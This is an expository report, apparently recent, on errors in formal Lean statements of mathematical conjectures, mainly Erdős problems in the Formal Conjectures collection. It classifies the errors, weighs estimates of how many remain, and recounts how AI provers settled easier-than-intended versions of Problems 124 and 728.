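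The statement of Problem 274 was wrong because of a familiar word. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, and a *coset* is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, the even numbers are a subgroup of the integers, and the odd numbers are a coset of that subgroup. An *exact covering* splits a group into finitely many cosets so that each element is in exactly one. The integers, for instance, split into the even numbers, the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and those that leave remainder 3. The last two are cosets of the same subgroup, the multiples of 4.

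The problem is whether any group has an exact covering by two or more cosets that all differ in size. Herzog and Schönheim conjectured that none does. They compared the subgroups by *index*, the number of cosets each subgroup has in the group.

The version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 274* applied a ready-made Lean definition called `Partition` to subgroups. For ordinary sets, the parts of a partition don't overlap and their union is the whole set, which is what the problem needs. But for subgroups, the definition requires only that the parts together generate the whole group, which is a much weaker condition.

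In the group of numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} together generate the whole group, since 3 + 4 leaves remainder 1 and repeatedly adding 1 gives the rest. They therefore counted as a partition into two parts of different sizes, although both contain 0 and neither contains 1 or 5. This made the literal answer "yes" for this group, but it was "no" for a group with only two elements, which has no two suitable parts. The theorem required the same answer for every group, so neither answer was provable.

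The same file stated that no finite abelian group (one in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter) has an exact covering of this kind. Mathematicians have proved this on paper, but the six-number example is a counterexample to the Lean version.

Correction number 1262 replaced `Partition` with a new definition of an exact covering, in which every element lies in exactly one coset. But the theorem using this definition, as Firsching and colleagues print it, still had a gap. It collected the subgroups behind the cosets into a set and required any two different members of the set to have different sizes. A set contains each member only once, so this requirement did not apply to two cosets of the same subgroup.

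The gap appears when any finite group with more than one element is split into single elements. These are all cosets of the one-element subgroup and all have size 1, but the statement counted them as cosets of different sizes, so the answer to the question became an easy "yes" for every such group. Google DeepMind's *Herzog–Schönheim conjecture*, which uses the same new definition, avoids this by comparing the cosets position by position. Problem 274 received a further correction, number 5805.

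### Wrong order, missing conditions

Misrepresentation is the most common type of mistake, with 140 cases. The formalizer writes "or" instead of "and", drops a condition, or puts "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. These mistakes don't depend on any peculiarity of Lean.

Erdős Problem 944 is an example of the wrong order. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (*vertices*) with lines (*edges*) joining some of them. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The problem is to find, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, a graph with chromatic number k such that removing any single vertex lowers the chromatic number, but removing any r edges does not. The graph can have any number of vertices.

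The Lean file introduced a vertex set V before the theorem, so the question became whether that one fixed set carries a suitable graph for every k and r. The answer is an easy "no" for every V. If V has ten vertices, no graph on it needs eleven colours. If V is infinite, a theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős says that any graph on it that needs k colours, with k finite, has a finite part that already needs k, so removing a vertex outside that part doesn't lower the chromatic number. The correction moved "there is a vertex set V" inside the theorem, after "for every k and r", so that V may depend on both.

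Weak Giuga numbers are an example that Firsching and colleagues give of a dropped condition. They are the composite numbers n that divide

1 + 1^φ(n) + 2^φ(n) + … + (n − 1)^φ(n),

where φ(n) is the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n. "Composite" is essential, because every prime passes the test. The comment above the early definition left the word out. But in the change they print, the old Lean code already required n to be at least 2 and not prime, which is what composite means. The edit made the comment accurate and left the mathematics as it was.

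### What specialists leave unsaid

In analytic number theory, which studies the integers with methods from calculus, a claim about size usually means "for all sufficiently large N", but authors often leave that condition out. A Lean statement has to include it. For instance, the inequality N² > 100N is false for N up to 100 and true for every larger N.

Erdős Problem 510 concerns the sum of cos(nθ) over all n in a set A of N positive integers. The question is whether there is a fixed c > 0 such that, for every A, the sum is below −c√N for some θ. The early Lean version required this for every N > 0, while the corrected version requires it only for sufficiently large N.

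Here the change did not affect whether the statement is true. The sum averages 0 over a full circle, and its absolute value averages at least 1/2, so it falls to −1/4 or lower somewhere. If the claim holds for some c whenever N is at least 1,000, it holds for every N once c is reduced to 1/130 or less, because c√N is then less than 1/4 for all smaller N. The old and new versions are therefore the same hard problem, though the wording alone doesn't show it.

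The unstated condition in Problem 128 mattered much more. The problem is whether a graph with n vertices must contain a triangle (three vertices all joined to each other) if every subgraph on at least half the vertices has more than n²/50 edges. This is meant to apply only to *induced* subgraphs, which keep every edge of the graph between their vertices. Subgraphs in general may leave out some of those edges. The Erdős Problems site used only the word "subgraph", and the Lean version followed it.

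No graph can meet the condition as literally stated, because one subgraph keeps all the vertices and none of the edges, so the claim that every graph satisfying the condition contains a triangle is trivially true. Adding the word "induced" makes it a serious problem. Keevash and Sudakov (2006), in *Sparse halves in triangle-free graphs*, call it one of Erdős's favourite conjectures and prove it only for graphs with at most n²/12 edges or at least n²/5. They avoid the ambiguity by referring to the edges that a set of vertices "spans", meaning all the edges between those vertices. *Forcing triangles with local edge densities*, a web page on the general version of the problem, uses the same word.

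The site's entry now says "induced subgraph", as a copy titled *Problem #128* shows. Adding the missing word "induced" was only one of the four corrections the Lean statement needed.

### Errors in the source

Fifteen errors arose because a statement changed as people repeated it. One example is Problem 918, which is about infinite graphs. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for the three smallest infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers. Erdős and Hajnal asked in 1968 whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. A 1969 paper has *equal to* ℵ₀ instead, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 918* calls a likely typo. An internal draft of the Lean statement also had "equal to".

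With "equal to", the question in the draft is easy to answer, because no such graph exists. If subgraphs may leave out edges, a subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices with no edges needs only one colour. If subgraphs must be induced, any ℵ₁ vertices of the supposed graph can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must then appear on ℵ₁ of them, since ℵ₀ colour classes that were all smaller than ℵ₁ could not cover them all. No edge joins two vertices of the same colour, so these vertices form an induced subgraph with chromatic number 1, not ℵ₀. Commenters on the Erdős Problems site found the argument for general subgraphs, and AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs.

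The word "induced" is also missing from Problem 918. Erdős and Hajnal included it in 1968, but neither the 1969 paper nor the website has it. The same omission made Problem 128 trivial, but here it makes no difference once the condition says "at most", because removing edges never raises the chromatic number.

The only error classed as mathematical is in Problem 728, where the informal wording lacked conditions that keep the question from being trivial.

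### What the 87 percent covers

The three translation types account for 252 of the 291 fixes, about 87%. The other 39 errors began in the source or in what it left unstated, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have reproduced them. Better AI translators, and AI reviewers that compare Lean code with its source, could remove most of the recorded errors. To catch the rest, as with the cubic case of Problem 978, someone has to know the field, look up the original paper, or notice that a supposedly hard problem is suspiciously easy.

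These are shares of the errors that people found and fixed, and some kinds are easier to find than others. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing any graph theory, but needs some knowledge of the subject or an earlier version of the problem to notice that "subgraph" should be "induced subgraph". Firsching and colleagues say that, for a Lean expert who doesn't know the field, errors get harder to fix from the translation level to the source level. If source-level errors are also harder to notice, the source and its conventions probably account for more than 13% of the remaining errors.

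The division into six types is also rough, as Firsching and colleagues say. They count Problem 128 under implicit conventions, but note that it could be a reporting error, because a 1993 paper by Erdős says "induced subgraph". Moving it would leave the 13% unchanged, since neither type is a translation error.

The border between semantic errors and implicit conventions matters more for the total. The polynomial-growth error counts as semantic because Lean's natural numbers include 0. But someone who writes "for all n" in a textbook and means n ≥ 1 has left out a condition, and that is how Firsching and colleagues describe an underspecified source. The odd-coefficients error is more clearly semantic, since nobody reading a quadratic on paper would think of its x³ coefficient. If a quarter of the 103 semantic errors belonged with the implicit conventions, translation's share would fall from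 87% to about 78%. Translation would still be by far the largest group, so the ranking is much more certain than the exact percentage.

*FormalRx* (2026) divides the errors differently. One of its classes covers places where Lean's behaviour departs from mathematical convention, including expressions that Lean groups in an unintended order. This class combines errors that Firsching and colleagues split between "syntactic" and "semantic". *FormalRx* calls an error "semantic" if it corrupts the mathematical content and makes the proof trivial or impossible, so the definition depends partly on the error's effect. When an error fits two classes, the more specific one takes priority. For example, the polynomial-growth error could count as a wrong range for a variable or as a faulty helper definition, and it would be classed as a wrong range.

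*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a class for source problems that are ambiguous, ill-posed or false as stated. The class also includes Lean statements whose answer contradicts the source's solution, which Firsching and colleagues would normally count as translation errors. A "source error" figure from one of these studies therefore can't be compared directly with the 13% here.

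## How often are the statements wrong?

The best evidence is a check of 100 randomly chosen statements from Formal Conjectures, of which 14 were unfaithful. None of the 100 was an open conjecture, so the error rate among open conjectures, the main targets for AI provers, is still unknown. Dividing published counts of corrections by published counts of statements gives percentages between 4% and 14%, but these are not error rates.

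### Corrections per hundred statements

Firsching and colleagues reported 291 corrected misformalizations in Formal Conjectures in May 2026, when the collection had 2,615 statements. Their revised paper of 12 November repeats the figure of 291, although the collection had grown to 7,559 statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 merged fixes and 3,604 statements in Formal Conjectures as of 2 October. That paper presents a separate set of 50 research theorems in Lean and cites Formal Conjectures to show how common misformalizations are.

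| Source of the counts | Date | Fixes | Statements | Fixes per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firsching and colleagues, first version | May 2026 | 291 | 2,615 | 11.1 |
| Browning and colleagues | 2 October 2026 | 511 | 3,604 | 14.2 |
| Firsching and colleagues, revised version | 12 November 2026 | 291 | 7,559 | 3.8 |

The last column is a ratio of fixes to statements, not an error rate. It rises over the summer and then falls by a factor of almost four in six weeks, but the quality of the collection did not change that way. The November ratio divides an old count of fixes by a new count of statements. Using the latest figure for each gives 511 fixes to 7,559 statements, or 6.8 per hundred, which still leaves out every fix merged after 2 October.

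The two autumn statement counts also look incompatible, probably because the October count leaves out supporting material. If both counts covered the same kinds of entry, contributors would have added about 7 statements a day from May to October and then about 96 a day until 12 November. The project's website hides test statements and basic facts about new definitions by default, so a total taken from the site is smaller. Without those entries, the collection had 1,993 statements in May and 4,807 in November. The October count of 3,604 fits between these figures, with growth of about 11 statements a day before it and 29 a day after.

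Browning and colleagues don't define their count, so this is an inference. The figure would fit about equally well if they had counted only open conjectures and solved research problems, which numbered 1,865 in May and 4,565 in November.

On either reading, the rise from 11 to 14 fixes per hundred statements mostly disappears. Leaving the hidden entries out of the May total as well gives 291 fixes for 1,993 statements, or 14.6 per hundred, compared with 14.2 in October. Both rates are about one fix for every seven statements.

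### Why a count of fixes is not an error rate

An error rate is the share of statements that are wrong at a given moment, so counting corrections doesn't measure it. Erdős Problem 128 needed four corrections and Problem 274 needed at least two, while one correction to a shared definition, such as polynomial growth, repairs every theorem that uses it.

Some fixes also leave the mathematics unchanged. The edit to weak Giuga numbers only made a comment accurate, and the edit to Problem 510 replaced a hard question with an equivalent one. Whether such cases count as errors depends on the purpose. They matter to people who use the collection as a reference, but they don't affect whether a prover's success is genuine.

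The number of statements is also a poor denominator because it includes test statements, most of which have Lean proofs and so can't be false. Their share of the collection grew from 18% in May (467 of 2,615) to 28% in November (2,144 of 7,559). Adding a thousand facts like τ(2) = −24 would lower the number of fixes per hundred statements without making the conjectures any more accurate.

The biggest problem is that the number of fixes depends on how hard people look. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers who examine half of it and catch four-fifths of the errors there will make 80 fixes, leaving 120 wrong statements. If they examine all of it equally well, they will make 160 fixes and leave 40:

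| Statements examined | Fixes per 100 statements | Statements still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4% |

The collection with twice as many fixes has a third as many remaining errors. Many fixes can therefore result from careless writing, careful checking or both.

### The audit of 100 statements

To estimate how many errors remain, someone has to take a random sample and check every statement in it, including those that nobody has complained about. Firsching and colleagues did this for FC100SolvedSet1, one of the frozen subsets that they use to compare AI systems. They found 14 unfaithful statements among the 100:

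- 7 were still valid problems, at least as difficult as the intended ones.
- 4 were unprovable.
- 3 were weaker than intended, so a proof would establish less than the source claims.

Every statement in the sample had already passed human review and entered a release, so the 14% measures errors that remained after the project's checks.

The 14% figure is an estimate from a small random sample of 100 statements, and a different sample would probably have contained a few more or a few fewer errors. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22% for the whole group sampled, which was every statement except the open conjectures. That group had 1,586 statements in May. At 14%, about 220 of them would have been unfaithful, with an interval of about 130 to 350.

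The interval accounts for chance in which statements were sampled, but not for errors that the auditors missed. Firsching and colleagues therefore call their 14 a lower bound. Another round of checking often finds more errors. In Browning and colleagues' own set, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already reviewed.

#### What was in the sample

The subset's name suggests 100 solved research problems, and the first version of the paper described it that way. In fact only half of the sample is research:

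| Category | In the sample | Share of the group in May |
|---|---|---|
| Solved research problems | 50 | 53% |
| Test statements | 34 | 29% |
| Basic facts about definitions | 9 | 10% |
| Textbook exercises | 7 | 8% |

The sample closely matches the group, as a random sample should. But 14% is then an average over research theorems and simple checks, and the error rates of the two may be very different. Firsching and colleagues sort the 14 errors by their effect, not by category. The rate for solved research problems therefore depends on how many of the errors were among those 50 statements:

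| Errors among the 50 research problems | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (in proportion to their number) | 14% | 7–26% |
| 10 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 14 (all of them) | 28% | 17–42% |

In the last case, the research rate is twice the headline figure. It could also, in principle, be lower than 14% if most of the errors were in tests and exercises.

Existing proofs make that unlikely, at least for the four unprovable statements, because any statement with an accepted Lean proof is provable. In May, 84% of test statements and 90% of basic facts had a formal proof, compared with 17% of solved research problems. If the sample had the same proportions, about 52 of its statements had no formal proof, and about 41 of those were research problems. On average, about three of the four unprovable statements would therefore be research problems.

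The other ten errors are harder to classify, because a provable statement can still be a wrong formalization. That kind of error is unlikely in a check that a sequence begins 1, 3, 7, but more likely in a research theorem, which may have several hypotheses and a definition written specially for it. The rate among solved research problems is therefore probably above 14%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

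### Do the errors matter for scores?

Firsching and colleagues conclude that the 14 errors have little effect on the scores of AI systems. Three scores allow a rough test of this conclusion. AlphaProof had 50 successes with its larger search budget and 45 with one-sixteenth of that budget, and the newer DeepMind system had 66.

The three weakened statements can raise a system's score by at most three points, and the four unprovable ones can lower it by at most four. The other seven still test ability fairly, even though they differ from the problems the contributors meant to write. On this view, the conclusion is right, and no plausible correction would turn a score of 50 into 66.

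The newer system's lead also holds when all 14 unfaithful statements are excluded. Up to ten of the system's 66 successes could have been on those statements, since it can't have proved the four that are unprovable. It therefore proved between 56 and 66 of the 86 faithful statements, or 65% to 77%. The same calculation gives AlphaProof 47% to 58%. The ranges don't overlap, so the newer system stays ahead whichever statements each of them solved. But AlphaProof's results at its two budgets differ by only five points, and their possible ranges on the faithful statements overlap widely.

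*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, relies on a related argument. It concedes that misformalized statements are probably easier to settle, but says they seem unlikely to favour one language model strongly over another. All the models are tested on the same faulty statements, so a comparison between them can be sound even if every score is somewhat too high.

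This defence works for comparing provers, but not for deciding whether an AI system has solved a particular open problem. In a set of known theorems, an unprovable statement only makes one point unattainable. In an open conjecture, the same mistake can produce an apparent refutation, as in the Goldbach example, and a weakened statement can produce an apparent proof. Unprovable and weakened statements together made up 7 of the 100 in the audit (95% interval 3% to 14%). Errors at that rate have little effect on a test score, but they can account for a large share of reported AI successes on open problems, because genuine successes are rare.

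### Does each correction leave fewer errors?

Firsching and colleagues also argue that every error caught lowers the number remaining. This is true for a fixed list of statements, except when a correction leaves another fault in place, as happened with Problem 274.

The collection is growing, however. Firsching counted 782 open and solved research statements in 2025. There were 1,865 by May 2026 and 4,565 by November. Each new statement can contain an error, so the number of errors falls only if people remove them faster than contributors add new ones.

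By a rough calculation, the number of flawed statements in the collection fell between May and 2 October only if fewer than about 14% of the new statements were flawed when they were added. The project merged 220 fixes in that time and added 1,611 statements, not counting tests and basic facts. These figures assume that both counts of fixes were made by the same rule and that the October statement count leaves out tests and basic facts. The calculation also assumes that each fix removed exactly one flawed statement.

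The rate in the audit was also about 14%, with a wide margin of error, so the number of flawed statements may have risen or fallen. The share of flawed statements could have fallen even if their number rose, because the collection was growing quickly. That also depends on the quality of the new statements, which the audit did not cover.

The group of statements that the audit sampled has grown from 1,586 to 5,917 since May, so nearly three-quarters of them are new. The mix of categories has hardly changed, and solved research problems still make up about half. The audit can't show whether contributors and reviewers have become better with practice or have had less time for each statement.

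### Are open conjectures more or less reliable?

If 14% of the 1,642 open conjectures were unfaithful, that would be about 230 statements. There are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower rate.

An open conjecture has no known proof to check its formal statement against. Its source may be a single sentence in an old survey paper, whereas a solved problem usually has a published theorem with its hypotheses written out. This suggests that formal statements of open conjectures contain more errors than those of solved problems.

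Open conjectures attract more attention than solved problems. AI companies run provers on them repeatedly, which is likely to expose any flaw that makes a conjecture easy to prove or disprove. The same flaw in a solved problem may go unnoticed because nobody expects a reward for proving it. Solved results also tend to be more complicated to state. A conjecture may be only that some quantity is bounded, while the theorem that partly answers it may contain explicit constants and ranges that a contributor has to copy correctly.

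#### Errors that proofs brought to light

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems then in the collection. The agent settled nine. After each success, experts on the team checked the Lean statement against the original conjecture.

Two of the nine, Problem 125 and the first part of Problem 741, were wrong because of the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers describes what share of the numbers up to N belong to the set as N grows. If that share approaches a limit, the limit is the set's natural density. Otherwise the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower and an upper density, which are the lowest and highest values that the share keeps coming close to.

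Problems 125 and 741 originally used the word "density" without specifying which kind, and the agent found proofs that work if it means natural density. Under that definition, a set whose share of the numbers fluctuates between 20% and 30% forever does not have positive density. The wording is now "lower density" in Problem 125 and "upper density" in Problem 741. The agent then settled the corrected versions too.

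Two out of nine is a high proportion, but it may not hold for the whole list. Flawed statements are often easier to settle, so an agent is more likely to settle them than sound ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues also describe expert checks only for the statements that the agent had solved, which leaves the other 344 unexamined. The run does show that an ambiguity can remain in a reviewed statement until somebody proves the statement.

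#### Well-known problems that resisted attack

Epoch AI provides some evidence in the other direction. Its benchmark has 68 statements of important open Erdős problems, 50 of them from Formal Conjectures. Over repeated attempts, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68. It made another 172 attempts on the remaining problems and settled none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

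If many of the 50 borrowed statements had been trivially true or false, a strong prover should have settled them quickly, so such errors are probably rare in this group. But Thomas Bloom chose the problems as the most interesting and apparently difficult on the Erdős Problems site, and well-known problems get more scrutiny than most. Even in a random sample of 50, finding no trivial errors would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

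Failed attempts also can't reveal an error that leaves the problem just as hard. In the audit, such errors were half of the total.

#### Statements that others reused

A third group had to decide which of the collection's statements were good enough to borrow. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, built a benchmark of 200 research problems, 110 recently solved and 90 open, and took 140 of its Lean statements from Formal Conjectures. They used 93 unchanged and adapted 47:

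| Part of the benchmark | Unchanged | Adapted | Share adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems | 69 | 21 | 23% |
| Recently solved problems | 24 | 26 | 52% |

The 23% figure is not the error rate for open conjectures. Yao and colleagues give one example of an adaptation that corrected the mathematics, in which the Lean version had a stronger constant than the problem as posed. Other changes may have affected only the format, since every item had to fit a common template. They also kept only 136 of the 1,061 statements they screened for the open part, so those they kept are probably better than average. The unchanged statements may also contain errors that the reviewers, all AI agents, missed.

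The solved problems needed changes more than twice as often as the open ones, which fits the idea that solved statements are at least no more reliable. Another possible explanation is that a solved problem in the benchmark had to match the scope of a particular published solution, which could require changes even to a good statement.

These three pieces of evidence make it unlikely that a large share of the well-known open conjectures are trivially flawed. They don't establish an error rate for the other conjectures, and they provide almost no information about flawed statements that are still difficult.

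### What would measure the remaining errors

The obvious next step is to audit FC100OpenSet1, the frozen random sample of 100 open conjectures. Its statements come from 88 different files, so one badly written file could not distort the result much. Firsching and colleagues report no such audit. The later subset FC100OpenSet2 is unsuitable because it is not a random sample.

A sample of 100 conjectures would estimate the error rate to within about seven percentage points if the true rate is near 14%. To get within three points, auditors would have to check about 390 of the 1,642 open conjectures. That is a lot of work, because for each one they would have to find the original source and ask someone who knows the field what it meant. AI systems could do part of this work by trying to prove and disprove each statement and its simplest cases.

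Auditors could also estimate how many errors they had missed. Suppose two auditors check the same 100 statements separately. One finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second auditor caught 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If the second auditor catches 40% of all errors, the total is about 20. Together they found 14, so they both missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors are likely to overlook the same unstated conventions.

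The published results would need to give each statement's category, the snapshot it came from, and whether the error made the statement easier, impossible or merely different. Publishing these details for the 14 errors already found would show how many were in research problems.

A better record of corrections would show how many separate statements had been wrong before they were fixed, how long the errors lasted, and whether newer statements need fewer corrections than older ones did at the same age. Each merged fix would need to list the statements it changed, when each error entered the collection, and whether the fix changed the meaning.

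## What happened when AI proved an easier statement than the one intended?

In late November 2025, an AI system proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean within hours. In early January 2026, two AI systems working together proved one version of Problem 728, and a better version two days later. Mathematicians accepted the proofs as correct but disagreed over the statements, because both problems, as circulated, were easier than the questions Erdős seems to have wanted answered.

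### Problem 124 and the number 1

Problem 124 is about sums of powers of several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. A sum can include any powers of each base, but each power at most once per base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 100 = 81 + 3 + 16, where 81 and 3 are powers of 3 and 16 is a power of 4. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is such a sum, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The condition is necessary. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, Carl Pomerance observed that if the fractions add up to less than 1, infinitely many numbers are not such sums.

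The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. It is the zeroth power of every base, so if it counts, three bases supply three separate 1s. When Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the problem in a 1996 paper, they excluded the 1s by allowing only the k-th and higher powers of each base, for some fixed k of at least 1. They also required the bases to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős left out these restrictions when he repeated the problem in two collections published in 1997.

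If the 1s are allowed, an old result called Brown's criterion settles the question. It applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order, possibly with repeats, that begins with 1. If each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. To see why, suppose the entries so far add up to S and have sums that include every number from 0 to S. Adding the next entry, x, to each of those sums gives every number from x to S + x. Since x is at most S + 1, the two ranges leave no gap.

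To apply this to Problem 124, put the powers of all the bases in one list. With 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Let x be the next entry. For each base d, the list already contains 1, d, d² and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. These powers add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. Therefore x is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires. The answer is "yes" for every positive whole number, not only the large ones.

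Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no choice of entries adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Brown's criterion doesn't apply, and the problem is to show that such gaps eventually stop.

#### The proof and the reactions to it

The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures through Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover. Aristotle returned a short proof of the version with the 1s.

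Firsching and colleagues say that the Lean statement also had a fault, an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof did not use. An extra hypothesis normally weakens a theorem. Luckily, the same argument works without this one, but someone had to look at the proof to find that out.

News of the result reached the Lean community's chat server on the morning of 30 November. In the thread, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for two checks "before everyone goes crazy". He wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was faithful to Erdős's idea, and someone to check that the literature did not already contain a solution. He wrote that if both checks succeeded, this would be a very rare event.

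Thomas Bloom replied about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that this problem was very easy, about the level of a mathematics competition. The harder version from the 1996 paper seemed to be still unsolved. Bloom also objected to the phrase "open for 30 years", since probably nobody had seriously tried the problem in that time. Bloom had only copied it onto the website.

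On the site's forum, Bloom admitted that such a short proof would normally have been suspicious, because the four strong mathematicians who wrote the original paper should have spotted it. The Lean check removed that doubt. Bloom planned to keep the problem listed as open and add the missing condition. Alexeev agreed, writing that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. He suggested that the site could also list the two versions as separate, linked problems. Terence Tao put Problem 124 in a new category of low-hanging fruit, problems that a technical flaw in the description had made unexpectedly easy.

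Formal Conjectures now has a separate theorem for each version. In May 2026 Google DeepMind credited the proof of the easier version to Alexeev and Aristotle, and described the harder one as a conjecture of the four 1996 authors, with no solver. OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that autumn, so the May description is weak evidence about the harder version's status now.

The same file credits the 1996 paper with a proof for the bases 3, 4 and 7. But its comment describes the theorem without excluding the 1s, and that version follows immediately from Brown's criterion. The comment has probably dropped the same condition that Erdős's later papers dropped.

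### Problem 728: a question with a one-line answer

Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. In 1968 Erdős showed that if a!·b! divides n!, then a + b exceeds n by at most a constant times log n. In a 1975 paper, he and three co-authors asked how large the excess a + b − n can be under a weaker condition, that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. In the version on the Erdős Problems site, a and b must be larger than εn for some small ε > 0, and the question is whether the excess can be greater than C log n.

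Taken literally, the question has the trivial solution a = b = n. The excess is then n, and both sides of the divisibility condition equal n!·n!. Since n exceeds C log n for large n, the answer is "yes", but we learn nothing about factorials from it.

This is the only case that Firsching and colleagues classify as a mathematical error in the source. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* repairs the statement by adding an upper bound, so that the excess must lie between C log n and C′ log n for any chosen constants C < C′. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), a readable account of the AI proof, also requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. Either condition rules out a = b = n for large n.

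The Lean version still requires only one triple (a, b, n) for each choice of constants, not infinitely many. With ε = 1/100, C = 1 and C′ = 2, the triple a = 10, b = 3, n = 10 is enough, because the excess a + b − n is 3, which lies between log 10 ≈ 2.3 and twice that, and both sides of the condition equal 10!·3!. But the statement as a whole is not trivial, because it covers all constants, including very small ones. If C′ = 0.1 and ε is unchanged, an excess of at least 1 forces n above 22,000, so b must be more than 220. Choosing a = n then fails, because it makes b equal to the excess, which is less than 0.1 log n.

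#### Three days in January

Kevin Barreto, who had posted the redundant proof of Problem 333 at Christmas, announced a Lean proof of Problem 728 on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary prose, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. According to Sothanaphan, the website's statement of the problem was vague at the time, and it wasn't clear whether Barreto's version was the intended one. The forum's users decided that the proof was a partial result and agreed on what the full problem should be.

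The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could prove the version that the forum had settled on. The response was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The people involved had chosen which version to prove. Some users thought that someone had also supplied a mathematical idea between the two runs, but Barreto said that this was a misunderstanding.

The theorem is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and an excess between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the excess is k. The condition is then that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k divides the central binomial coefficient from Problem 730, which is the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m.

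Kummer proved that the exponent of a prime p in that coefficient's factorization is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in binary, 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, and the coefficient, 20, is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. So the proof needs an m that produces many carries in every prime base up to 2k, and none of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k can be divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. A counting argument shows that, for a large M and k close to a constant times log M, only a small share of the numbers between M and 2M fail to meet these conditions.

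Tao said that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. A forum user with a record of finding old solutions to supposedly open problems searched the literature and found none for this one. But the method was close to that of a 2015 paper by Pomerance. When forum users asked him about it, Pomerance replied on 11 January that modifying that paper's argument should give a similar result, and he then wrote a note with a slightly stronger result.

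### Who decides what Erdős meant?

Erdős died in 1996, so other people have to decide what he intended. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each problem that Erdős had stated ambiguously. For Problem 728, the forum's users did this together. Google DeepMind says only that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

The evidence for the intended version is much stronger for Problem 124 than for Problem 728. The harder version of Problem 124 appeared in a paper decades before anyone ran an AI system on it. For Problem 728, the intended version is inferred from two premises: Erdős would not knowingly have asked a question that a = b = n answers, and the earlier theorem makes log n the natural scale for the excess. Both are reasonable, but they don't determine one exact wording, as the two different repairs show.

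Rewriting a problem after an AI has solved it can seem like unfairly changing the standard for success. In the chat thread about Problem 124, nobody argued that the easy version should count as a solution of the 1996 problem, but Erdős had published that easy version twice. The main argument for rewriting is that a trivial answer doesn't help anyone who cares about the subject. A fair rewrite should exclude only the unwanted answers and be written before the attempt it will be used to judge. For Problem 728, the forum agreed on the intended statement only just before the successful run.

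It is more doubtful that Problem 728 was "open" in the usual sense. The question dated from 1975, but the version that AI solved was much newer. Tao dates the reconstruction to the preceding few months, while according to Sothanaphan the forum settled on the exact statement only after Barreto's first announcement. Either way, hardly anyone had had time to try it, and Tao says that the faulty wording helps explain why nothing had been published. The problem was unsolved, but it had not withstood 50 years of effort. Pomerance's quick note suggests that an expert could have solved it earlier if someone had asked the right question.

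In the Zulip Chat Archive thread, Joseph Myers concluded more generally from Problem 124 that there is no clear division between solved and unsolved problems. A problem may have a forgotten solution, follow almost immediately from a known result, or have received little attention. Its literal statement may also be much easier than the intended one, and people can then reword it to keep the idea but rule out the easy argument.

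### 700 problems read literally

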